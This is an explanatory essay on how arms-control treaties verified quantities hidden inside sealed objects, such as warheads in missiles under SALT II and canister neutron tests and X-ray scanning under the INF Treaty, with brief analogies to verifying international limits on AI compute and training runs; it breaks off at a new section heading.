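# Verifying hidden quantities in arms control: warheads inside missiles, and what the record suggests for AI compute and model instances

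## Why some limited quantities cannot be counted from outside

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to limit weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a briefing for the US Congress, defines verification as the process one state uses to assess whether another is complying. States have found it fairly easy to verify limits on large objects in the open, such as missile silos and submarines in port. Limits on something inside a sealed object are much harder to verify, and nuclear warheads on missiles are the case with the longest record.

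The Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile kept in an underground silo, could carry one warhead or ten, and a satellite photograph of the silo would look the same either way. A warhead is the nuclear explosive device. Each one sits inside a reentry vehicle, a heat-shielded shell that brings it back through the atmosphere. The reentry vehicles and the platform that holds them under the nose cone make up the front section of the missile. A missile with several warheads, each aimed at its own target, has multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. Missiles and bombers are both delivery vehicles.

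States watch one another's delivery vehicles with national technical means, the treaty term for satellites, radars and other monitoring equipment that a state runs without entering the other's territory. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), another study for Congress, includes a 1989 interview in which a Soviet general told a military newspaper that satellites could resolve objects 20 to 30 centimetres across, enough to see every player on a soccer pitch. But even images this sharp cannot show how many warheads are inside a closed nose cone.

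The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) reports that US intelligence could count deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers "with virtual certainty", but could not, on its own, reliably monitor how many reentry vehicles a deployed missile carried. In September 1990, the Soviet Union declared that every deployed SS-N-18 submarine missile carried only three. The Director of Central Intelligence acknowledged that his agencies could not tell whether this was accurate.

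Even if a declaration were honest, the missile could still have room for more warheads. Soviet engineers had apparently tested another submarine missile, the SS-N-23, with as many as ten reentry vehicles, while negotiators planned to count it as carrying four. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that loading ten warheads on each missile would increase the total on a submarine with 16 missiles from 64 to 160. Such a rapid increase, using capacity a state already has, is called breakout. It is less clear how much the Soviet Union would have gained, because each warhead would have a smaller yield if a missile carried ten rather than four. The United States could also have responded by loading twelve warheads instead of eight on each of its Trident II missiles.

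### Three answers to a hidden quantity

Negotiators have three basic options for limiting a quantity they cannot see. They can limit the containers that hold it, use a rule to assign each container a number, or open the containers under agreed conditions.

Limiting the container requires each side to reveal the least secret information. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s produced limits on launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, which each side could count with its own satellites. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a 1980s advocacy paper, attributes this choice to Moscow's refusal of on-site inspection, without which nobody could verify warheads. Launcher limits are less accurate because a cap on silos does not limit what is inside them. Even the link between launcher and missile holds only for some designs. A big fixed silo was a reasonable indicator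 of one deployed missile, but mobile missiles travel in canisters and need much simpler launch facilities, so a spare one in a warehouse matters more.

A counting rule fixes how many units an object counts as, whatever it really holds. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which set a ceiling of 6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles, assigned each missile type a number of warheads, a method called attribution. Such a rule makes monitoring much more certain. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence doubted that anyone could monitor real loads, but had high confidence in monitoring the number credited under the rules. Both sides still had to give up some secrecy, because the rule needs evidence to support it, and START obliged them to broadcast their flight-test data unencrypted.

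The larger problem is that the agreed number can be deliberately inaccurate. In 1990 the United States had 310 bombers and 5,146 air-launched weapons, or almost 17 per aircraft, yet under the proposed rules a bomber without long-range cruise missiles would count as one warhead. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the two countries could legally deploy several thousand warheads above the nominal 6,000. Both governments knew the rule undercounted warheads, and it preserved options for American planners.

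Opening the container gives the most accurate count but also reveals the most. START allowed ten inspections a year of the reentry vehicles on missiles. On submarines, inspectors were to look into an open launch tube at warheads under a fitted shroud, so they could count the shapes without seeing the warheads themselves. New START, its 2010 successor, relied on declaring and inspecting each missile's load. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads covered the actual number on deployed missiles but still counted one per bomber, so a single treaty can combine actual counts with a fixed counting rule.

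Inspections also cost money, most of it spent on protecting secrets. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of US and Soviet land-based missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment put the direct cost of American inspections under the treaty at about $40 million a year. Preparing many hundreds of American sites for a possible visit could cost tens of billions of dollars. Preparing only tens of sites might cost a few hundred million.

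States can sign an agreement without choosing any of the three. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but had no agreed definition of what to count. According to the Congressional Research Service, each government declared the number it wished to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

### Correctness and completeness

Whichever answer the parties choose, they start from declarations. A declaration can be incorrect, meaning that it is false about the items it lists, or incomplete, meaning that it leaves items out.

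Inspectors can check the correctness of a declaration by sampling. Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner declared, and inspectors open ten missiles chosen at random from a large force. The chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they open twenty, it is 88%. Inspectors would therefore probably catch significant cheating within a few years, even if they left most of the force unopened.

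This sampling cannot reveal a missile at an undeclared site. The inspecting side has to search for one, and its confidence depends on how well it knows the whole country. In 1992 the Director of Central Intelligence said "we can neither confirm nor refute" Soviet figures for missiles in storage. He could say only that the Soviets had probably not run a large programme to hide several hundred or more. The INF Treaty had the same gap. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* sets out the American inspection rights and states plainly that they did not guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden missiles.

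The terms correctness and completeness come from a different setting, the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Panda and McKeon (2026), two nuclear policy specialists, complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI treat safeguards and arms control verification as one activity. Under safeguards, an international agency checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and tries to detect in time any diversion of enough material to matter for weapons. In arms control verification, states judge each other's behaviour under a protocol they have negotiated. Its form varies by treaty. Verification under the INF Treaty was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban works entirely at a distance.

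The difference affects how hard it is to check that a declaration is complete. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards meant to prevent diversion to weapons, so any undeclared stock of material is itself a warning. Where the evidence allows, the IAEA draws a "broader conclusion" that it has found no sign of diverted or undeclared material. It had done so for 74 countries at the end of 2022, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2024* from Hiroshima for Peace. START's parties, by contrast, each kept thousands of legal warheads and the bases, crews and workshops to service them, so a party could hide an extra missile among its legal ones. This is why the Office of Technology Assessment thought a total ban on a type of missile would be easier to monitor than a limit on its number.

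### What access gives away

States seldom let others look inside, even when doing so would show whether they are complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could allow inspections. According to the paper, states also hold back because inspections can reveal their weaknesses. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

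They set this out as a bargaining model in which one state may arm and the other may monitor it. With no cooperation beyond ordinary spying, a deal holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a covert effort to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war. G is what the cheater gains from being armed, compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. Better detection raises the left side, so a deal needs a minimum level of monitoring to survive, which is the transparency requirement.

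Inspections raise τ, but they may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Above some level of openness, that state would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal, and the inspected state, expecting this, would refuse. This maximum level is the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below it. In the model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, however tempting it was to cheat.

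Iraq in the 1990s is a stark example of how inspections can expose more than the weapons being limited. The office charged with concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting the office or the palaces would have helped the American campaign to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspectors at these places after it had suspended the programmes, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which could be counted without inspectors because they took years to build in open yards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

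The cases are persuasive evidence of what officials worried about, but weaker evidence that the trade-off decided the outcome, since Coe and Vaynman chose the three cases and other factors also influenced each one. Some scholars they cite hold that no inspection could have proved Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site. Vaynman has since put more weight on domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can itself make an agreement possible.

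Verifying warhead limits therefore depends in practice on which other secrets sit next to the limited item, or are "colocated" with it in the 2019 article's term, and on whether a procedure can separate them from it. The shroud in the submarine tube is a small example of such separation. An impartial third party could also keep them separate by reporting only whether a state had complied, provided both sides trusted it and neither had penetrated it.

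### How much verification is enough

The Congressional Research Service notes that no treaty is "100% verifiable", and American governments have not required that. In the 1970s they called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. Reagan administration officials thought this too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which was also supposed to catch lesser violations that called for a political response. In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, defended the INF Treaty in 1988 by saying he had high confidence, "not perfect confidence", that the Soviets could not keep a militarily meaningful force without some indication reaching Washington. Effective verification has since generally meant timely detection of violations that matter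 militarily. Verification can miss one hidden warhead and still meet this standard, but it might not if it missed several hundred.

How much uncertainty to accept in monitoring is a political judgment. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how many covert missiles would be militarily significant, and they declined to give a number. The committee also admitted that it was comfortable with START in large part because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The same gaps in monitoring would have caused much more concern while the Soviet Union still existed. Inspection quotas have not had a scientific basis either. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that neither figure came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did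 not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

### The counterparts in AI

An agreement on AI might limit accelerators (the specialised chips that fill a data centre), the work done on them, or the number of model instances. Writers use "model instance" in several senses; here it means a running copy of a trained model. Compute means computing capacity or the computing done with it, and is usually measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on data. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. Daley's test case is a US–Chinese agreement to declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, much as missile silos are, but the same accelerators can train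 a model one week and serve customers the next. Verifying a limit on training therefore requires checking the work done inside the building, and the records of that work may hold commercial and military secrets.

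## SALT II: counting every missile of a type at its tested maximum

SALT I (1972), the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear missiles, limited launchers, which satellites could count, but did not count warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critic's study, puts the permitted number of land-based launchers at about 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States.

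MIRVs then let both sides add warheads under these limits. By the mid-1970s the United States had finished deploying the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads. Its land-based force had about 2,200 warheads, with no increase in launchers, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The Soviet Union, which had larger missiles and more of them, later overtook it by adding MIRVs too.

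Launcher limits also did little to control missile size. The Soviet SS-11 had a volume of 69 cubic metres, and its replacement, the SS-19, had about 100. SALT I allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15%, and American intelligence found no silo that exceeded this. The United States had announced that it would treat any missile above 70 cubic metres as "heavy", a class with its own limit, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition.

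### Once MIRVed, all MIRVed

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty still counted launchers, but it set separate limits on those for MIRVed missiles, according to The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in all, falling to 2,250 in 1981. At most 1,320 of these could be launchers of MIRVed missiles or bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Each side could have at most 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles, with no more than 820 of them on land.

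These ceilings left room for growth. In the two governments' agreed data for November 1978, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had 550 launchers for MIRVed missiles on land and 496 on submarines. The Soviet Union had 576 and 128, so it could have added 244 more on land.

Since neither side could see how many warheads a missile in a silo carried, the treaty relied on each missile type's flight-test record. The rules are in the treaty's agreed statements, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979). A missile type counted as MIRVed once its owner had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if it had also been tested with one. If a launcher held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a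 MIRV launcher, except test and training launchers.

American officials had long urged this rule, which *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a paper for Congress, calls "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". It mattered most for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, because the Soviet Union had tested all three with both single and multiple warheads. Moscow could still deploy the single-warhead versions, but they would count against its limit on MIRVed missiles.

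The parties also recorded the largest number of reentry vehicles with which each MIRVed type had flown:

| Missile | Owner and basing | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States, land | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States, submarine | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States, submarine | 7 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union, land | 4 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union, land | 10 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union, land | 6 |
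| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union, submarine | 7 |

For the land-based missiles, these figures were caps, so neither side could test or deploy a type with more reentry vehicles. Each side could introduce one new type of light land-based missile with up to ten. Submarine missiles of every type had a looser cap of 14, so the United States could deploy the Trident C-4 with eight reentry vehicles although the list gives seven. According to a footnote in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States; Salt II Treaty and Related Documents* (1979), the list counted only reentry vehicles actually released in tests, and including simulated releases would have made the figure eight.

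SALT II counted simulated releases made after 1 May 1979. The platform that holds the reentry vehicles, called the bus, manoeuvres to aim each one before releasing it. The number of these manoeuvres in a test could not exceed the cap, whether or not a release followed. Otherwise a state could have practised aiming 14 warheads while releasing ten.

SALT II also set two minimum weights for reentry vehicles on existing types of land-based missile. If a missile carried several reentry vehicles, they could not be lighter than those its owner had already tested, which made it harder to fit more of them. If it carried a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight, which is the combined weight of its reentry vehicles, aiming equipment and decoys. The second rule made it harder to develop a MIRVed missile while appearing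 to test a single-warhead one.

### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The launcher rule caused problems at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. A US intelligence estimate posted by The Black Vault counted 120 SS-11 launchers there in October 1972. By 1976 the fields had 180 launchers, all of the design that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19, but some still held SS-11s, which were not MIRVed. Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that there was "no hard evidence on the mix".

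In Geneva that September, Soviet negotiators agreed to count all other SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers as MIRVed, but wanted the two fields treated as a special case. They said more of the 180 launchers there held missiles without MIRVs than with them.

Carter pressed the point a year later with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko called the issue "artificially contrived" and insisted that American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by their visible features. He then agreed to count all the launchers at both fields within the 820, though he called the decision painful. In agreeing, he relied on Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles. The final treaty names both fields and counts every launcher there as MIRVed.

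Iklé's memorandum was secret and written for his own government, which suggests that the American uncertainty was real and not a bargaining position. The Soviet concession was substantial. The two fields took up 22% of the allowance of 820, and if the Soviet statement of 1976 was accurate, more than 90 of the launchers held no MIRVed missile then. Moscow could recover the loss only by replacing the remaining SS-11s with MIRVed missiles, so the rule gave it a reason to add warheads.

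To avoid a repeat, the parties agreed that any launcher they later built or substantially altered would have visible design features showing whether it was for MIRVed missiles. The requirement did not apply to work already under way.

### Bombers and their cruise missiles

Bombers posed a similar problem, because only those that carried long-range cruise missiles counted towards the 1,320 ceiling. At a secret hearing in November 1977, Senator John Glenn asked how either side would know which bombers had the missiles, when "they look the same as any other" (printed in Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978).

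The treaty relied mainly on "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. Satellites and other national technical means had to be able to verify them. A stripe of paint would not qualify, because it doesn't affect what the aircraft can do. The Soviet Union agreed to add such differences to the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. For existing bomber types such as the B-52, any externally visible difference was enough to distinguish aircraft that carried cruise missiles from those that didn't, even if it was unrelated to function.

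SALT II limited each side to an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles per bomber equipped to carry them. Each bomber counted as carrying the most that any bomber of its type could take on one mission, and existing types could carry no more than 20. A side with 100 B-52s carrying 20 missiles each and 50 bombers of a new type could therefore deploy 150 × 28, or 4,200 missiles. The B-52s would account for 2,000, leaving 2,200, or 44 for each new bomber.

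Each of these aircraft counted as one toward the 1,320 ceiling, the same as a missile with ten warheads. Carter told Gromyko that the difference of 120 between the 1,320 and 1,200 ceilings gave the United States room for such bombers, which would balance the Soviet advantage in very large missiles.

### Flight tests and encrypted telemetry

The missile rules worked only if each side could watch the other's flight tests. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before it was reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. According to Lowenthal, radar and other sensors could observe the release of reentry vehicles even when a Soviet missile stayed within Soviet territory.

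Throw-weight was harder to measure because analysts had to follow the whole flight, and they depended largely on telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test. They needed precise measurements because under SALT II a missile could count as a new type if its throw-weight differed by more than 5% from an existing missile's, and each side could have only one new type of land-based missile.

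The Soviet Union encrypted some of its telemetry. American critics said this already violated SALT I, which banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. They cited the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile. American analysts later decoded its telemetry and, according to the Heritage Foundation, concluded that it had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel would have given it intercontinental range. The State Department nonetheless cleared the Soviet Union of withholding test data in a way that hindered verification.

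SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry, except where deliberately denying the data "impedes verification of compliance". The treaty did not list the data that verification required. Moscow could therefore treat encryption as lawful until Washington showed that it needed the missing data, while Washington could object whenever encryption hid something relevant to a limit. But to show that it needed the data, Washington would have had to identify what it was missing, which would have revealed something about what it could intercept.

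Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body that negotiated over compliance questions but did not rule on them. Lowenthal reports frequent accusations of harmful encryption in the years up to 1982, although American officials denied that the encryption had impeded verification. START I later replaced this arrangement with an agreed exchange of telemetry.

### Tested capability and actual load

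Glenn mainly objected that a test might not show everything a missile could carry. He said a missile could release four or five reentry vehicles in view of American sensors while its bus had room for 50 or 75. He cited a 1974 estimate by James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, that the Soviet Union could put up to 33,000 warheads on its existing missiles if it made them small enough. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied that using an untested system was a "terribly big risk for anybody to take".

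Vance's reply is persuasive for a load far above anything tested, and the final treaty's rules on simulated releases and minimum weights strengthened it. It is less persuasive for a modest increase on a well-tested bus, and it has no bearing on how many warheads a missile carries below its cap. The Minuteman III had flown with seven reentry vehicles, but the United States said it had deployed no more than three and promised not to test or deploy it with more. Soviet sensors might have detected a new test with seven, but they could not have confirmed that the missiles in the silos held only three.

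Other critics attacked the caps as too generous. *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, calculated that the Soviet Union could legally have 6,152 warheads on its MIRVed land-based missiles, with ten on each of 308 SS-18s and six on each of 512 SS-19s. The arithmetic is right, and SALT II set no overall limit on warheads. But the calculation was possible only because the treaty capped the number of warheads per missile for each type, and American planners could use the result as an upper bound without inspecting silos.

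Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* objected that counting launchers instead of missiles invited breakout. It described a Soviet exercise in reloading as many as forty SS-18 silos. The treaty banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites, but it did not limit how many missiles a side could own. US intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly the Soviets could reload in wartime.

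In its February 1978 report to the Senate committee, the Carter administration judged the planned treaty adequately verifiable, although some cheating might go undetected. It argued that American analysts would call a slightly less than 50% chance of detection "low confidence", but a Soviet planner would probably see it as a high risk. The report gave no evidence of how Soviet planners judged such odds.

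Lowenthal calculated what would happen if a later treaty limited total warheads and counted each missile at its tested maximum. The 550 Minuteman IIIs would count as 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. The 308 SS-18s would count as 4,312 instead of 2,108, since the Soviet Union had reportedly tested the missile's ability to dispense 14. Each side would have an incentive to load its missiles fully, because empty warhead places would count anyway. START I instead assigned each missile type a negotiated number.

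### Observance without ratification

Neither country ratified SALT II, so it never took legal effect. The Senate did not approve it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Carter and later Ronald Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that both states honoured its terms until 1986, a year after its planned expiry. Some American politicians disputed Soviet compliance at the time. In *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, Symms (1985) accused the Soviet Union of new SALT II violations and asked Reagan to report them before his Geneva summit.

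## Measuring through a closed canister or hull: the INF Treaty and the 1989 Black Sea experiment

The INF Treaty of 1987 gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to a treaty summary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. Because the treaty banned these missiles outright, it needed no elaborate counting rule. Inspectors still had to tell banned missiles from legal ones, and in one case the clearest difference was the number of warheads inside a sealed canister.

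The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on its launch vehicle, and the Soviet Union planned to station some of these missiles at former SS-20 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an extract from the official history of the American inspections. They argued that only the number of warheads distinguished the two missiles in the field.

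For most containers, INF inspectors relied on size and weight. The two governments set the rules in a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989. Inspectors could look inside a container if it was at least 99% as large as a banned missile in every dimension and at least 97% as heavy. Loaded SS-25 canisters would presumably have met both conditions every time, so the memorandum exempted them and provided a radiation test instead.

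According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. The treaty eliminated missiles but let each side keep the nuclear devices, which it could remove before destroying the rest of the front section.

### The physics of passive detection

Passive detection means measuring the radiation that an object emits by itself. A nuclear warhead emits neutrons and gamma rays, which are high-energy photons. Most of the neutrons come from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without anything striking it. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues calculated in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (1990) that a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons a second, while a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium emits fewer than two. Nearly all the plutonium's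 neutrons come from the isotope plutonium-240, which makes up only 6% of the metal.

The American and Soviet scientists who wrote the paper used simplified warhead models to estimate how far away a detector could be. Four kilograms of plutonium produce about 224,000 neutrons a second. Some of these split further nuclei and release more neutrons, so about 400,000 a second leave the warhead. They spread out over a sphere, which means that doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter. The signal equals the natural background when

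S / 4πr² = b

S is the number of neutrons leaving the warhead each second, b is the background, typically about 50 neutrons per square metre per second at sea level, and r is the distance at which the signal equals the background. If S is 400,000, r is about 25 metres. The faintest model, with 12 kilograms of uranium surrounded by tungsten, emitted 30 neutrons a second. Its signal would equal the background about 20 centimetres from the centre, which is inside the warhead. Both distances assume that the detector has some shielding against neutrons from other directions.

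A detector can pick up a signal weaker than the background if it counts for long enough, because the signal grows in proportion to time while random fluctuations in the background grow only with the square root of time. But range increases only with the fourth root of the counting time, so counting for an hour instead of a minute less than triples it. For the plutonium models, the range was 15 to 40 metres after one minute and 40 to 110 metres after an hour, depending on the size of the detector. For the faint uranium model, it was still under a metre after an hour. These ranges are theoretical maximums, since they assume a steady background that the operator already knows.

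The scientists doubted that either country had a warhead as faint as the uranium model, but thought one could probably be designed. Many uranium weapons would be easier to detect by their gamma rays. If the model had a layer of depleted uranium instead of tungsten, a detector could register its gamma rays from 8 to 15 metres away within a minute. But gamma rays are easier to block than neutrons, because a fairly thin sheet of lead or tungsten absorbs many of them.

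An inspector can also use active detection, sending X-rays or neutrons into the object. High-energy X-rays can show a dense core, or the shielding that conceals one. A neutron beam can split uranium or plutonium nuclei, making the object emit more neutrons. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) describes a case in which customs officers screened a container they considered high-risk and their equipment missed the uranium inside, and it recommends active methods as more reliable. But active detection costs more, can endanger people nearby and may expose design secrets.

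### The neutron test at former SS-20 bases

In the passive INF test, inspectors measured the intensity of fast neutrons outside the canister and compared it with readings from a known SS-25. They therefore did not have to calculate how many neutrons a Soviet warhead should emit, which would have required knowing its design.

First, the Soviet Union had to be sure that the American detector could do nothing beyond its intended measurement. The United States delivered three detectors. Soviet officials could choose one to buy and examine for 30 days before deciding whether to allow that kind of equipment. The other two stayed at the point of entry in American tamper-proof containers, inside a store that neither side could open alone. Soviet technicians could partly dismantle the detectors, and the Americans could then test that they still worked.

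An American team took the reference measurements in the summer of 1989, at one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s. Under the memorandum, the Soviet Union would present nine canisters of each type, and the Americans would choose two of each to measure. Each canister lay horizontally, and the team took readings across a flat area of up to four metres by four, no more than half a metre beneath it. This area was centred under the joint between the canister's front cover and body, close to where the neutron signal was strongest.

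The points were half a metre apart. There were 57 on this grid, nine along the top of the canister and seven on a vertical line beside it, and the parties could add up to 24 more on the grid. They took two readings at each point, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30%. Afterwards the Americans chose one canister of each type for the Soviets to open, so the Americans could check that the reference missiles were what the Soviets said they were.

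A later inspection needed far fewer readings. The inspectors calibrated the detector with a standard neutron source, then chose up to ten of the grid points, along with up to four on top of the canister. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 reference at the same point, the missile passed. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister.

If the reference reading at one point was 100 counts, an inspection reading between 50 and 150 would pass. Three warheads that each emitted as much as the SS-25's single warhead would give about 300 counts from a distance. Close to the canister, the pattern would also differ because three warheads would spread the source over a wider area. The 50% tolerance therefore allowed for variation between missiles but was probably tight enough to catch an unaltered SS-20.

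Anyone shielding an SS-20 to make its readings resemble those of an SS-25 would have had to imitate the pattern as well as the total, without knowing which points the inspectors would choose. The memorandum also let the inspectors pick one canister for the Soviets to open after all had been measured, even if every missile had passed. At a base with nine canisters, a single disguised SS-20 would have had a one in nine chance of being discovered this way at each inspection, however good the disguise.

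A failed reading led only to a look inside. This made the test easier to accept, since a false alarm meant the Soviet Union lost a little secrecy but was not accused of anything. The readings revealed little because the detector counted neutrons without recording a detailed spectrum. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes how inspectors later used neutron detectors for a simpler task, checking whether an object declared non-nuclear really was.

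Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the SS-25 test as a physical measurement that trained experts could validate against an objective standard. They argue that AI systems have no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. This comparison holds AI to a higher standard than the neutron test met. The test only identified which of two known missile types was in the canister, and did not predict what anyone would do with the missile.

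### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The neutron test dealt with missiles already at their bases. Each side also kept up to 30 inspectors permanently outside a plant in the other country to watch what left it. Both plants had produced banned missiles. Monitoring began in July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans lived outside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets outside a plant at Magna, Utah.

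Votkinsk still shipped SS-25s, so a banned missile might have left among the legal ones. The only exit was a monitored gate with one railway line and one road, where infrared beams measured each vehicle leaving. Railcars shorter than 14 metres could leave without further checks. The Soviets had to open any longer railcar for inspection unless they declared that it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. When they declared such a missile, inspectors measured its canister and X-rayed part of it.

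The X-ray machine, CargoScan, was meant to show whether a railcar contained the second stage of an SS-20. A railcar rolled past a narrow beam at about 15 centimetres a second, and the machine built up an image with a resolution of about 7 millimetres. A complete image would have shown the Americans the inside of a modern Soviet missile, so the memorandum restricted what they could see.

Inspectors could image the cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, which was 307 centimetres long, with margins of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. They were not allowed to image the middle 139 centimetres of the missile's width, so they saw only strips along the top and bottom. These strips included the four points where the casing began to curve, which was enough to work out the length of the stage.

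Both sides monitored the edges of the beam with radiation detectors fixed to the railcar, and the Soviets could shield the rest of the missile. If the beam strayed outside the agreed area, the Americans had to erase the image and start again. Information barriers for warheads later used equipment in a similar way to limit what an inspector learned. Besides using CargoScan, the Americans could check a canister by asking the Soviets to open its front.

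At Magna, the two governments chose not to use an X-ray machine and instead let Soviet inspectors look at and measure every large missile stage that left the plant. The United States gave up more visual secrecy there but avoided having to agree on how a complicated machine would work.

American technicians at Votkinsk had the main parts of CargoScan in place by November 1989 and installed the X-ray source in January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the way the machine stored images on magnetic tape, to the joint operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised the system and its procedures, but the Soviets disagreed, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

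In March, a missile left the plant while the two sides were still arguing over whether the machine was ready. The memorandum allowed a railcar to go unscanned if the Americans could not repair a fault within four hours, unless Soviet actions or an event outside either side's control had caused the fault. Secretary of State James Baker protested personally, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. The newspaper also reported that the protest arose from a narrow technical dispute. Baker's involvement suggested that the administration feared conservative critics would use the incident against the next arms treaties.

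Delegations from both capitals flew to Votkinsk to work out a solution. According to *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, a recollection published in The Moscow Times in 2015, the missile that left was a legal intercontinental one. If so, the crisis was about access to evidence rather than a banned missile.

American officials had some idea of the difficulty beforehand. A June report on the first year of inspections (Los Angeles Times, 1989) said that the United States had sometimes used technological "overkill" and that complex monitoring instruments had caused delays. Officials thought the equipment might still prove necessary for verifying a treaty on strategic weapons. The Votkinsk dispute supports both views. The machine let inspectors check what they could not with a tape measure outside the canister, but it also gave the two sides many more details to disagree about.

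### A warhead aboard the Slava

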